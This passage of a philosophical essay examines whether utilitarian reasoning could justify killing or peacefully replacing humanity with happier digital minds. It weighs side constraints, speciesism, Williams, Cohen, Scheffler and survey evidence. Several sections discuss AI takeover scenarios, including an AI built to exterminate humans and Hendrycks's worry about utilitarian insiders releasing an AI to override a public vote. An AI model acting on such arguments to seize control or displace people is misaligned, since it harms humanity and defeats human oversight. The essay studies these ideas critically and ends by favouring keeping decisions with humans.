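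He is defending negative utilitarianism, and he concludes only that people who reject it because it could justify mass killing can't comfortably adopt traditional utilitarianism instead. But Suboptimal Earth is a particular problem for the argument from value per unit of matter, because people who accept the Yield premise expect the better replacements to become possible, while philosophers usually treat such cases as remote thought experiments.

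Some utilitarians welcome at least part of the conclusion. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagined a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot" and hoped that such beings would one day take our place. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not endorsed killing anyone to bring this about.

### Side effects, uncertainty and cooperation

Most utilitarians would say that killing people is a bad way to raise the total in practice. A surgeon who killed one patient to give the organs to five others would cause grief and make people afraid of hospitals. But if everyone died painlessly and without warning, no human would be left to grieve or be afraid, so the most familiar utilitarian objection to murder is weakest when the murderer kills everyone. The new minds might be afraid, though, since whoever killed us for being inefficient could kill them once a better design came along.

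Uncertainty is a stronger reason for restraint. An AI built to wipe us out and fill space with happiness might kill us and then create nothing good, or create enormous suffering. Knutsson agrees that a careful, peaceful approach is plausibly best for a traditional utilitarian. By Bostrom's estimate of how much delay is worth accepting to reduce risk, killing everyone to avoid a thousand-year peaceful handover would be a mistake if it raised the chance of failure by more than one in a million.

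That comparison assumes people will eventually hand over the resources. If they never did, a utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of a violent takeover against the loss of whatever resources humanity kept. Knutsson adds that an agent might one day be confident enough in an AI's values that the killing would have the highest expected value. He also questions the common assumption that killing everyone is easier than killing and replacing everyone. He thinks AI is among the most feasible causes of human extinction and is also especially likely to leave many sentient beings in existence.

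Another reason for utilitarians not to kill is that people who plot against everyone else make enemies, and they usually achieve more of what they want by compromising. Knutsson considers this a strong reason for both negative and traditional utilitarians. However, a group powerful enough to kill everyone at once would no longer need anyone else's cooperation on Earth.

He also discusses a more exotic version, in which a very large universe may contain many agents like us who face similar choices. If we choose to kill people who stand in our way, that is some evidence that these agents will also do things we would hate, which lowers the expected value of our killing. This argument depends on an unusual decision theory, in which we should count the evidence our choice gives about distant agents as well as its effects.

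Finally, a utilitarian can argue that following firm rules against killing gives better results than calculating each time. Knutsson answers that killing everyone could still be right under the theory, even if a person with the best habits would never do it. The best habits may also differ between people. If vast amounts of wellbeing were at stake, it could be best for a president or corporate leader to be prepared to kill. These arguments against killing may well stop a sensible utilitarian, but they all depend on facts that could change.

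### Lives that are not open to trade

John Rawls thought the problem was how utilitarians add up benefits and harms. A woman may sensibly endure an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, since she bears the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians reason about society in the same way, even though one person may bear the pain while another gets the benefit. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* quotes Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Suboptimal Earth is an extreme example, because all the people harmed are dead before anyone benefits.

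In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that society is not a being that accepts sacrifices for its own good. There are only different people with their own lives, so their rights act as side constraints on what anyone may do, rather than as goals. Someone whose goal was to minimise killing would kill one person to stop a gang from killing five, but someone who accepted a side constraint against killing would refuse.

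This can look irrational, because if killing is so terrible, we should presumably want less of it. The best answer is that the constraint is about what each person can demand of us. The one person can complain that we would be using up her life for other people's purposes. The five have a grave complaint against the gang and perhaps a claim to our help, but we would not be using them.

Nozick also invented the utility monster, a creature that gains far more from whatever we give it than we lose by giving it up. A utilitarian would seem to have to give it everything, including our lives. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiary is much the same. Killing everybody to make room for a trillion separate minds, each about as happy as a contented person, also seems wrong. Our horror at the monster could be unreliable, because it may be hard to imagine a single creature happy enough to outweigh a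 planet's population, but we can easily imagine the trillion minds.

If those trillion minds already exist and need our electricity to survive, the case is harder. They can complain if we let them die, and we might owe them a share of it. A constraint against killing doesn't determine how large that share should be.

### Are people containers for value?

Chappell tries to show that utilitarians can respect the separateness of persons. He describes Connie, who has two poison victims and enough antivenom for one. Because the total will be the same whichever she saves, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that this is a deep moral mistake, because Connie wants only a large total and treats the two people as interchangeable ways to get it.

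But a utilitarian can instead value each person's wellbeing separately, so that there are as many ultimate goods as there are people. Chappell calls this view token-pluralistic utilitarianism. If Connie held it, she would feel torn between the two victims, and after saving one she would regret the other's death for that person's own sake.

The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that Chappell was attacking a straw man. As Chappell (2018) reports in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Lazar argued that total wellbeing is simply everyone's wellbeing taken together, so nobody could value the total for its own sake without also valuing each person's wellbeing for its own sake. An example from Chappell's original paper suggests otherwise. If we would enjoy a massage equally on either foot, we don't care which foot gets it, because we want the pleasure and each foot is only a means to it. It seems possible,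 but wrong, to care about people only as a means to total wellbeing in the same way.

Chappell's reply therefore seems to answer the complaint that utilitarians must see people as containers. However, it changes Connie's feelings more than her actions. In Suboptimal Earth, she would kill 8.3 billion people and regret each death separately. Chappell acknowledges that critics may still think utilitarianism is wrong about how to act.

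He also suggests that death, besides preventing future happiness, is bad in itself when it cuts short someone's plans and projects. A utilitarian who accepts this can refuse to kill a person and replace them with someone slightly happier. That could rule out killing the inhabitants of Suboptimal Paradise, where the gain from replacing them may be tiny, but a big enough gain would still outweigh the extra badness of their deaths.

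Chappell concedes that we can't want a merely possible person to be happy for that person's own sake, because there is no such person. He thinks we can still want each possible good separately. He leaves open whether we should prefer helping actual people to creating happier ones. If we should, he says, utilitarians could adjust their theory of value.

Later, in *Separate people have independent value*, he used the idea of separateness to argue against his opponents. If each person matters independently, then torturing five people to death must be five times as bad as torturing one to death. This is a good argument for counting every victim in full, but someone who accepts side constraints can agree that five deaths are five times as bad as one and still refuse to kill one person to save five.

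### Do the constraints give way?

An absolute constraint would forbid killing one innocent person even to save a billion. Few people can accept that, and Nozick left open whether we may break constraints to avert a catastrophe. McMahan thinks no constraint is absolute. But he also thinks that, in practice, constraints against killing and the priority of existing interests together always rule out replacing a person.

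This reassurance depends on which gains count toward the threshold. Suppose we may kill one person if doing so adds a million other lives. Killing everyone on Earth would then require a gain of 8.3 × 10¹⁵ lives, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is about 120 million times that. Even if the threshold were a trillion lives for each person killed, their estimate would be more than a hundred times the required gain. If creating a life counts as much as saving one, a large enough future would meet the threshold for killing everyone.

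Defenders of constraints should therefore say that preventing death or suffering can justify crossing the threshold, but creating happy lives never can. An absolute constraint is hard to accept because a billion people might die and could ask why we let them, and people who are never created can't make a similar complaint. With this restriction, the constraint forbids the killing in Suboptimal Earth, however large and happy the new population would be.

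Two dangers remain. Once enormous numbers of digital minds exist, saving them might justify killing us. If humanity were likely to fill the galaxy with misery, preventing that might also justify killing us. To refuse in both cases, someone would have to accept either an absolute constraint against killing or one with a threshold that rises with the stakes.

McMahan also thinks constraints are stronger for beings with higher moral status, which in his view depends on their psychological capacities. This doesn't imply that superior beings from another galaxy could use us as we use animals, a possibility Nozick had raised. A person's protection depends on her own status, so it doesn't weaken when a greater mind would benefit from her death. But a greater mind might have a stronger claim to rescue, which could make the threshold for overriding her protection easier to reach.

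### Risking everyone's life

Companies can endanger everyone without planning to kill anyone. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Franzen (2026) reports both statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, though he worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

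A 10 per cent chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 830 million deaths in expectation, but it isn't obvious that a constraint against killing forbids taking this chance. A constraint that forbade every risk of death would rule out driving to work, while one that covered only certain death would permit playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

Some defenders of constraints think the main wrong is using a person's death as a means to an end. AI developers don't need our deaths and would much prefer that we lived. But the roulette player may also hope that the gun doesn't fire, and he still wrongs the stranger. A plausible constraint therefore has to cover some risks of death even when nobody intends anyone to die.

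On the total view, one project can be far worse than another even if both put each individual at the same risk. Suppose one project gives each of us a separate one in a million chance of dying, and another has a one in a million chance of killing us all together. Both cause 8,300 deaths in expectation. The first will almost certainly kill thousands of people, and humanity will almost certainly survive it. The second will almost certainly kill no one, but it is far worse on the total view because it could end humanity.

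We accept the dangers of driving partly because nearly everyone benefits from roads, governments set the rules, and injured people can receive compensation. Nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. Who benefits also matters. Bostrom's timing models suggest that people alive today could gain enough extra years to make a large gamble worthwhile for them. But if the main purpose were to create happy digital minds, most of the benefit would go to beings who were never at risk.

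Even a gamble that favours the people exposed to it may need their permission. A surgeon can't operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds. Nobody can get the agreement of 8.3 billion people, and requiring it would mean giving up many useful technologies. A fair public decision might be an acceptable substitute when the risk is small and the people who bear it stand to benefit. A risk of one in a million is therefore open to debate, but it is very hard to see how a company could be entitled to impose a risk of one in ten.

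### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that the argument from value per unit of matter could lead people to take such a risk. His article appeared as newspapers and magazines were discovering effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, Smith (2026) wrote that the movement had influenced many people who now work at AI companies, especially Anthropic.

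Hendrycks claims that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, and that most of the utilitarians favour the total view. He cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. Critch thinks about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior and make the universe better, and another 5 per cent because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

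These figures are one researcher's estimates, and even if they are right, they don't show that the 10 per cent are utilitarians. Someone could think AI would be morally superior because it would be more honest or less cruel.

The other evidence is that AI companies have ties to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Hendrycks's essay, people from the movement also lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is good evidence that effective altruists have influence, but it doesn't show how many of them would trade human survival for a larger total.

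Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He worries about what utilitarians would do if they couldn't guarantee both human survival and a vast amount of wellbeing. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge, a utilitarian might regard this as locking in a terrible waste, and release an AI capable of taking control. She might hope that humans would survive but still think the risk worth taking. Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarianism in the industry an "insider threat".

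Hendrycks points to writers who are already willing to give up human control. Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson of Forethought has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. Hendrycks's scenario is still a fair warning about the theory, since a total utilitarian who trusted an AI's values would have no objection in principle to overriding the vote. But the quotations are little evidence that anyone plans to do so.

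### His alternative

Hendrycks suggests that as AI takes over more AI research, companies will depend less on their employees, and the US government could then block utilitarian influence within them. Meanwhile, he wants AIs to follow something closer to common-sense morality. His own theory, *Eigenism*, tells each agent to weight others' wellbeing by how connected they are to it:

> value of an outcome = sum of (connectedness × wellbeing)

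A mother can therefore care more about her son than about a stranger, and humans can care about AIs without giving them everything. Whether this prevents replacement depends on how the weights work. According to a critical blog post, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Hendrycks measures similarity by "Shapley mutual information". Shapley values divide a fixed total among contributors. If the weights work this way, adding a trillion digital strangers would mostly divide the same weight among more beings, which would largely remove the scale discount.

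Digital minds could still contribute more to the sum than humans if their happiness were intense enough. Suppose all humans together have a weight of 1 and all digital minds together have a weight of 0.001. If the average digital mind had 10,000 times as much wellbeing as the average human, digital minds would contribute ten times as much to the sum as humans. An AI that followed Eigenism would also give the most weight to whatever was most connected to itself, which might be its own copies.

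### Replies on the Effective Altruism Forum

A member of the forum shared the essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, calling it well informed and urging effective altruists to have an answer ready. One commenter thought the essay gave the false impression that effective altruists were generally happy for AIs to replace humans, when the movement is almost obsessively worried about extinction. A utilitarian could want humans to survive and stay in control because she doubts that AIs would feel anything, or fears that they would be miserable or create a bad future.

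This is right about many utilitarians today. But all these reasons could disappear if researchers showed that the AIs were conscious, happy and likely to remain so. Hendrycks asks what utilitarians would do then.

The same commenter complained that Hendrycks assumes impartial utilitarianism must be wrong because it can lead to a conclusion he dislikes. Slave owners would also have disliked its conclusion that they should free their slaves. The comparison shows that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a theory. But slave owners objected to giving up power over their victims, whereas people who reject Suboptimal Earth object to becoming victims. Their objection isn't merely selfish, since most of us would also think it wrong to kill the inhabitants of another planet and replace them with happier ones. That judgement doesn't prove impartial utilitarianism wrong, but a theory that contradicts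 it needs other strong support.

Another commenter attacked Eigenism for similar reasons. People often feel more connected to others of the same sex or nationality, so the theory might seem to justify sexism and nationalism. Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism. But the commenter said that a table in Hendrycks's paper gives a family dog about 75 per cent as much moral weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. If so, the theory departs from common-sense morality about as far as the one Hendrycks wants to replace.

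Someone else argued that even people who want happy AIs to succeed us have no good reason to build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control its goals, because it would pursue whatever arbitrary aims it ended up with rather than human or artificial wellbeing. Another member replied that if one of those aims were its own wellbeing, it might achieve that very well while wiping us out. A total utilitarian would then have to know how happy the machine was to judge whether our extinction had been a disaster.

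## Is it a prejudice to prefer humanity?

Constraints against killing don't rule out a peaceful succession. If every couple freely chose to raise artificial children, nobody died early, and the successors lived better than people ever had, someone who still wanted there to be human beings would need another objection. Musk says Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humanity, and Shiller thinks it is ad hoc to value humans for being natural.

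### The charge of speciesism

The psychologist Richard Ryder used the word "speciesism" in a leaflet, and Singer took it up in *Animal Liberation* (1975). *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition, "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species. The argument behind the word is an analogy with racism. A racist gives more weight to the interests of white people simply because they are white. But skin colour doesn't affect how much a burn hurts, so it can't justify caring less about someone's burns. Species is a biological category too. If a digital mind suffers as much as a person does, the fact that it isn't human seems no better a reason to ignore its suffering.

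The charge of speciesism is most convincing when the digital mind already exists. It applies less clearly to people who would rather not create digital minds at all. A government that paid only white couples to have children, so that the country would stay white, would be racist even if it harmed no one directly. But that policy insults existing citizens, whereas no digital minds exist to be insulted before anyone builds them. The charge supports succession only if we also accept the total view or some other reason to create happy beings.

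The philosopher Shelly Kagan has questioned the analogy. Singer insists that "pain is pain", whoever feels it. According to BioEdge (2025), Kagan replies that Singer hasn't given enough evidence that sentience, the capacity to feel, is the property that matters. If Singer may treat the importance of sentience as obvious, a speciesist may want to say the same of being human. But the two claims are not quite equally obvious, because nearly everyone, including speciesists, agrees that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and speciesists add the further claim that some pains count for more.

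### Important to whom?

Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, answered the charge in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which we could be either important or negligible, so it is a mistake to assume that human beings have some definite measure of importance in it. The assumption is old, and he finds it in thinkers who disagreed about the measure. Renaissance humanists thought it was high. Luther thought we were wretched, but that God cared enormously about our wretchedness. Bertrand Russell, who wrote about our brief lives on a tiny planet, apparently put it close to zero. Williams also recalls that Frank Ramsey claimed to be less impressed by the size of the universe than his friends were.

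Human beings matter a great deal from our own point of view. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can, without asking how rational or self-aware they are. Williams thinks "it's a human being" is a reason in its own right. Anyone who acts on it is claiming only that humans are more important *to us*, which doesn't require them to be more important in any absolute sense.

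This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the size of the cosmos that we don't matter. It is much weaker against the scale discount, because Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill count lives rather than physical size. They can care about each of 10²⁴ future people from an ordinary human point of view. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, makes the similar objection that a person who judges that humans are *not* more important than other creatures is also judging as a human, and doesn't need a cosmic point of view either. So Williams's argument leaves humanists and their critics in the same position, but it doesn't refute the critics.

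### Is it like racism?

Williams also argues that people justify the preference for humans differently from the way they justified racism. Racists seldom treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason to discriminate. They either gave no reason or, when challenged, made false claims about the intelligence and morals of black people. We openly profess a belief in human rights, and we don't usually support it with further claims about what humans are good at. If we tried, we would have to say that the flourishing of language and technology is simply better than the flourishing of a great variety of insects, which would return us to the cosmic point of view.

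Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove the preference for humanity acceptable. Julian Savulescu objected that racists could drop their false claims and just say "he's one of us". Grau (2016) answers in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they might. That is a fair reading, but a racist who made no false claims would still be wrong, so the absence of false claims can't be what makes a preference acceptable.

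Williams also noticed that oppressed people can speak for themselves and demand a justification, whereas other animals never will, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. This difference doesn't apply to digital minds that can argue. But Williams had considered beings who could argue with us, and he made the best case he could for them.

### Which side are you on?

Williams imagines that aliens arrive who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. The resisters' slogan might be "Defend humanity", which he considers a genuine ethical appeal to loyalty, like the one a Basque makes when defending Basque culture.

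Williams then makes the case harder by supposing that the aliens conclude our faults are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He says a believer in universal moral principles might agree, though he doesn't claim that they would have to. He adds that a believer who hesitated couldn't be sure the hesitation wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

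Singer's answer, quoted by Grau, is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a wise judge would find our removal necessary to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but he says that if it really were necessary, we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept the verdict. Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resistance even if morality required us to give way. Grau points out that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether resistance could be *morally* defensible. Savulescu also accepts that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

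Singer's reply is braver, but it assumes that what is right doesn't depend on who we are. Most people reject that assumption when it comes to family. Common-sense morality lets a father rescue his own daughter before two strangers, so he isn't putting his tribe above morality when he does. The dispute is therefore about whether loyalty to humanity is more like loyalty to a daughter or to a race.

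*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) discusses a similar case. Two people are drowning on one side of a pier and one on the other, and you have time to rescue only one side. It seems permissible to save the one if he is your brother, but not just because he is the same sex or race as you. The paper suggests that an attachment can justify partiality only if it is valuable in some way. Our attachment to humanity seems to fall between attachment to family and attachment to one's own sex or race. We don't know most other humans, but we depend on what earlier generations built and taught us, and we can value that inheritance without despising anyone else.

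### What counts as human?

Savulescu's main complaint is that species is arbitrary. He asks us to imagine learning that half of the people around us are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he takes this to show that we don't care about species. Grau replies that it shows only that we don't care what people are made of. He argues that the everyday moral idea of a human being is older and richer than the biologist's. We would still think of our silicon neighbours as human, he says, because they had lived among us all along.

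Grau also cites the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. A corpse isn't rational and can't feel, so a list of valuable capacities doesn't explain why we treat it with respect. Concern for the relatives' feelings doesn't fully explain it either, because most of us would think it wrong to eat a dead man who had no relatives.

Grau's reply is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep the future biologically human. If silicon neighbours count as human because they share our lives, then artificial children whom we raise and teach, and who bury our parents with us, might count too. The loyalty that Williams describes would then favour successors who grew up among us over a swarm of blissful strangers, but not necessarily biological successors over artificial ones.

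### The observer who feels everything

Williams also attacks the way utilitarians try to correct for bias by imagining an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. He argues that taking in all that suffering for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. He concludes that our inability to care equally about everything is "a condition of our existence and our sanity", not a prejudice.

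Singer and Savulescu both objected that this observer notices only suffering. An observer who also noticed happiness might be glad that the world exists. Grau thinks the happiness would be little comfort. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who refuses to create a happy world at the cost of torturing one child to death.

But a judge can be too upset to judge well. A medic who felt every casualty's pain as her own couldn't decide whom to treat first, but that doesn't make it wrong to count the casualties equally. The nightmare is also a poor defence of humanity in particular, because the observer would be tormented by our world but would enjoy taking in a universe of digital minds that never suffered.

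Williams therefore gives people moral standing to refuse a succession, but he doesn't say that loyalty to our species outweighs everything else. Grau explicitly declines to say how much being human should count. A loyal human could still accept extinction if the alternative were terrible enough, as a loyal citizen might accept the defeat of a country that had started a monstrous war.

### Keeping what we have

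*Rescuing conservatism*, by the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), defends a conservative "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when we could replace a valuable thing with something better. Suppose a sculptor could make a somewhat finer statue, but only by destroying a fine one. Cohen thought that anyone who happily made the exchange would be treating the old statue as a mere vessel for value. This is close to the objection to treating a pig or a person as a container for pleasure.

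A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, distinguishes three grounds for the bias. A thing can have *personal* value because of its relationship to someone. It can have *particular* value as the very thing it is, apart from how much value it contains. And we should accept some things as given, without trying to shape them. Pugh and colleagues illustrate personal value with a family that keeps a barely serviceable dining table because a much-loved relative built it. For particular value, they imagine that we could build a grander Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the present one and using its site.

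Cohen himself applied the idea to human beings. He asked what we should do if genetic manipulation could eliminate envy, and answered that he would not want to remove all our bad features. One reason, he suggested, is that they help make us "the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". He thought we have reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain kind of value, and further reason because "they are us".

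In a peaceful succession nobody dies early, but humanity disappears, along with its languages and customs. Cohen's bias seems to apply to these things too. When the last speaker of a language dies, something irreplaceable is lost, even if every speaker lived to ninety and their grandchildren speak a language with better poetry. Similarly, an old forest can outlast all its trees. If we cleared it for solar panels that powered happier creatures, the gain would not cancel the loss of the forest.

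### How strong is Cohen's bias?

Cohen didn't regard the bias as absolute. Pugh and colleagues report that he would allow a sufficiently better replacement, though he thought it fitting to mourn what we had lost. He also refused to say how far we should act on the bias. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), that philosophers care more about which ingredients should go into the cake than about the proportions.

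The proportions matter a great deal here. Suppose we count a valuable thing that already exists as worth *k* times an equally good replacement:

> keep what exists unless the replacement is more than k times as good

If *k* is 10, the bias favors humanity over successors who would get five times as much wellbeing from the same resources, but not over Hong's super-beneficiaries, who would get a thousand times as much. A large enough gain in efficiency will overcome the extra weight that any fixed *k* gives human lives.

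Critics suspect that Cohen is merely justifying our habit of preferring whatever we are used to. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for that habit. People who object to both raising and lowering some quantity, such as human intelligence, need to explain why the present level is best. Cohen can pass the test without claiming that the present level is best, because his reason for keeping the statue was not that it was the best one possible.

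A harder objection is that we often replace valuable things without doing wrong. An artist may paint over a good picture to make a better one, and a country may replace a constitution that has served it well. These cases suggest that the bias covers only some valuable things, and Cohen's defenders have to say which. It covers people much more plausibly than paintings. We wouldn't want to swap our friends for strangers, even if the new friendships would be slightly better. A critic can call this a fortunate quirk of love and deny that it is evidence about value, but then even a loving friendship begins to look like a mistake about where the most value is.

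Cohen's idea doesn't favour humans for ever. Once a digital civilisation existed, it too would be a particular thing of value, and the bias would protect it from being replaced by a more efficient design. On the total view, each generation of minds should be replaced once somebody invents a better one.

The bias is also compatible with changes to humanity. Pugh and his co-authors point out that people who use technology to live longer or think better may be trying to improve humanity, not replace it, and that longer lives could preserve much of what Cohen valued. Cohen's argument is therefore stronger against a takeover by strangers than against the Cyborgs' plan to add components to their own brains.

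### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, asked whether nature matters apart from us. He imagined the last man alive after the collapse of civilisation, who destroys every living thing he can. We can suppose he does it painlessly. Routley thought traditional Western ethics had no objection, because no other person was left to harm, but that the man plainly did wrong.

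Routley's version includes animals, so a hedonist can object to what the man does because it deprives them of good experiences. To test the Experience premise, suppose instead that only the last man and plants remain, that the plants can't feel, and that no animals will ever evolve again. Just before he dies, the man burns down the last redwood forest. If that is still wrong because of what happens to the forest, good experience isn't the only thing of value.

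A hedonist could say that we are reacting to the man's character, since people who destroy things for fun are usually dangerous. That explains some of our dislike, but it explains less if he burns the forest absent-mindedly and we still wish it had survived.

Even if the forest has value of its own, Routley's case shows little about how much. The last man gains nothing by burning it, so the fire is a waste if the forest has any value at all. Clearing a forest to sustain a million happy minds would bring a large benefit, which could outweigh the loss. The case therefore gives ecosystems some weight that the argument from value per unit of matter leaves out, but it doesn't show that they should never be given up for something else. It also doesn't directly support preserving humanity, because a redwood forest might do very well after we had gone.

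### What we need from people after us

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, considers human survival from the perspective of people already alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He also borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early in that story either, but everyone knows there will be no next generation.

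Scheffler thinks many of our activities would seem pointless. A cancer researcher whose work will take fifty years would have little reason to continue, and people might lose interest in writing history or reforming institutions. He suspects even some pleasures would fade. If he is right, it matters to us that people we will never meet come into existence, and in some ways it matters more than our own survival, since we know we will all die and still find plenty worth doing.

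The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in a reply printed in the same book, doubted that so much would lose its point, since music would still be beautiful and a toothache would still need treating. How people would react is an empirical question, and Scheffler's answer is a conjecture. But his argument requires only that some of our most important projects depend on later people, and projects that take several lifetimes obviously do.

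Scheffler's argument has mixed results when applied to Shiller's plan. Extinction over a thousand years might not trouble us much now. Scheffler discusses the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, and we laugh because the end is so far off. The last few human generations would be much more like the people in James's novel, except that they would have artificial children. Much of what Scheffler thinks we need would survive if those children wanted to cure diseases, finish the histories and sing the songs, but none of it would survive if they were lumps of hedonium.

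His argument implies that present people have a large stake in what comes next, and so a reason to care about the future that doesn't depend on adding up all future happiness. But we can still weigh a stake against other things, so the argument doesn't make their lives or human survival non-negotiable.

### What do people actually think?

In 2021 the psychologist Matti Wilks and colleagues asked adults and children aged five to nine whom they would save if they couldn't save everyone. Nearly all the adults would save one human rather than even a hundred dogs, but many of the children would save several dogs rather than one human. So people seem to acquire at least part of the preference for humans as they grow up. That doesn't discredit it, because people also learn sound moral rules as they grow up, such as not hitting each other.

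For extinction, the best-known evidence comes from Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, who published a set of experiments in 2019 with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's and asked people to compare three outcomes:

- **A:** There is no catastrophe.
- **B:** A catastrophe kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
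- **C:** A catastrophe kills everyone.

Most people ranked C as the worst. The researchers also asked which difference was greater, the one between A and B or the one between B and C. Someone who thinks extinction is *uniquely* bad, because it also ends the future, should choose the second. In one of the main samples, only about 23 per cent did.

That answer makes sense if people were counting the dead. With today's population, 6.6 billion more people die in B than in A, and another 1.7 billion die in C. When the experimenters gave other groups a version in which the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to a little under half. A similar share gave that answer about the extinction of zebras.

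In another version, the survivors would recover and humanity would have a very long future, better than today in every way, with no wars or crime and much less suffering. Roughly three-quarters then found extinction uniquely bad. So people do care about the future that extinction would prevent, at least when they are told it would be very good.

A supporter of succession may find this encouraging, because it suggests that people care about how good the future is and not just whether the species survives. But the people in that future were human, so we can't tell from the result whether participants would have been just as happy to leave the utopia to digital minds. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same future to different groups and vary only who lives in it: our descendants, uploaded humans, or artificial strangers. They would also have to ask separately about futures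 happier than ours and futures only as happy, since people might accept successors for a large gain but not a small one.

The infertility version, in which nobody is killed, comes closest to Shiller's plan. Slightly more than half of the participants given that version didn't find extinction uniquely bad. That doesn't imply approval, since they could have thought that leaving 80 per cent of people childless was already a tragedy, and most would presumably have been appalled if someone had caused the infertility on purpose.

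No survey can settle whether it is right to prefer humanity. Majorities have approved of slavery, and the participants might have changed their minds after a week's discussion. But philosophers on all sides test their theories against judgements about cases, so it helps to know whether other people share those judgements. Public opinion also matters directly to any plan that depends on consent, such as Shiller's, which needs nearly everyone to agree for many generations.

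### Humanists organise

In March 2026 a coalition of organisations launched *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose stated purpose is to keep humans in charge of artificial intelligence. Its diverse endorsers include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (America's main federation of trade unions), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the campaign group Pause AI.

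Such different groups can agree that humans should be in charge because they don't need to share a reason. A Christian may believe that God made humans in his image, while a trade unionist may want to protect jobs. Someone else might support human control only because today's AI is unreliable, and drop that support if AI became wise. The breadth of the coalition is good evidence that human control is popular, but it isn't evidence about whether humans deserve to keep control when better minds could have it.

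In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in AI Frontiers in November, Connor Williams (2026) argued that effective altruism is too closely tied to the AI industry to restrain it and "too open to handing the future to AI". He wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. AI Frontiers had also published Hendrycks's attack on utilitarians in the industry. If Williams is right about the movement's ties, that is a reason not to leave the decision to its members. It isn't a reason to decide in favour of humanity, because people with a conflict of interest can still have a sound argument.

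Some humanists prefer their own kind as they prefer their own family to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and they don't try to prove that humans are better. They would never agree to have their relatives sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and they see no reason to agree to it for the whole species. They grant that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans, but they don't think they need one.

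### Do humanists have to say what makes humans valuable?

Defenders of succession reply that this leaves the main question unanswered. People have many built-in preferences, including a taste for hurting their rivals that we expect them to suppress. A humanist who won't say what is good about humans seems unable to explain why people shouldn't suppress their preference for humanity too. But if the humanist names a quality such as kindness or creativity, defenders of succession can respond that an artificial mind could have more of it.

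The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. A mother may put her son first without showing that he is better than other boys. If someone asks why, she can point to the years she has spent raising him and how much he relies on her. Those are reasons to favour him, and they don't apply more strongly to a boy with better marks. Humanists can likewise appeal to a shared history and to unfinished work that earlier people left in our care. The wish to hurt a rival has no such defence, because its aim is to make someone worse off.

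But such reasons apply only to those who have the relationship. A stranger has no special reason to favour the woman's son, and an artificial mind with no ties to humanity would have none to favour us. If we gave it the power to decide, it would not have to accept our loyalty as an argument. Humanists therefore have good reason to keep that decision with humans, and to want any powerful AI to respect people's attachments.

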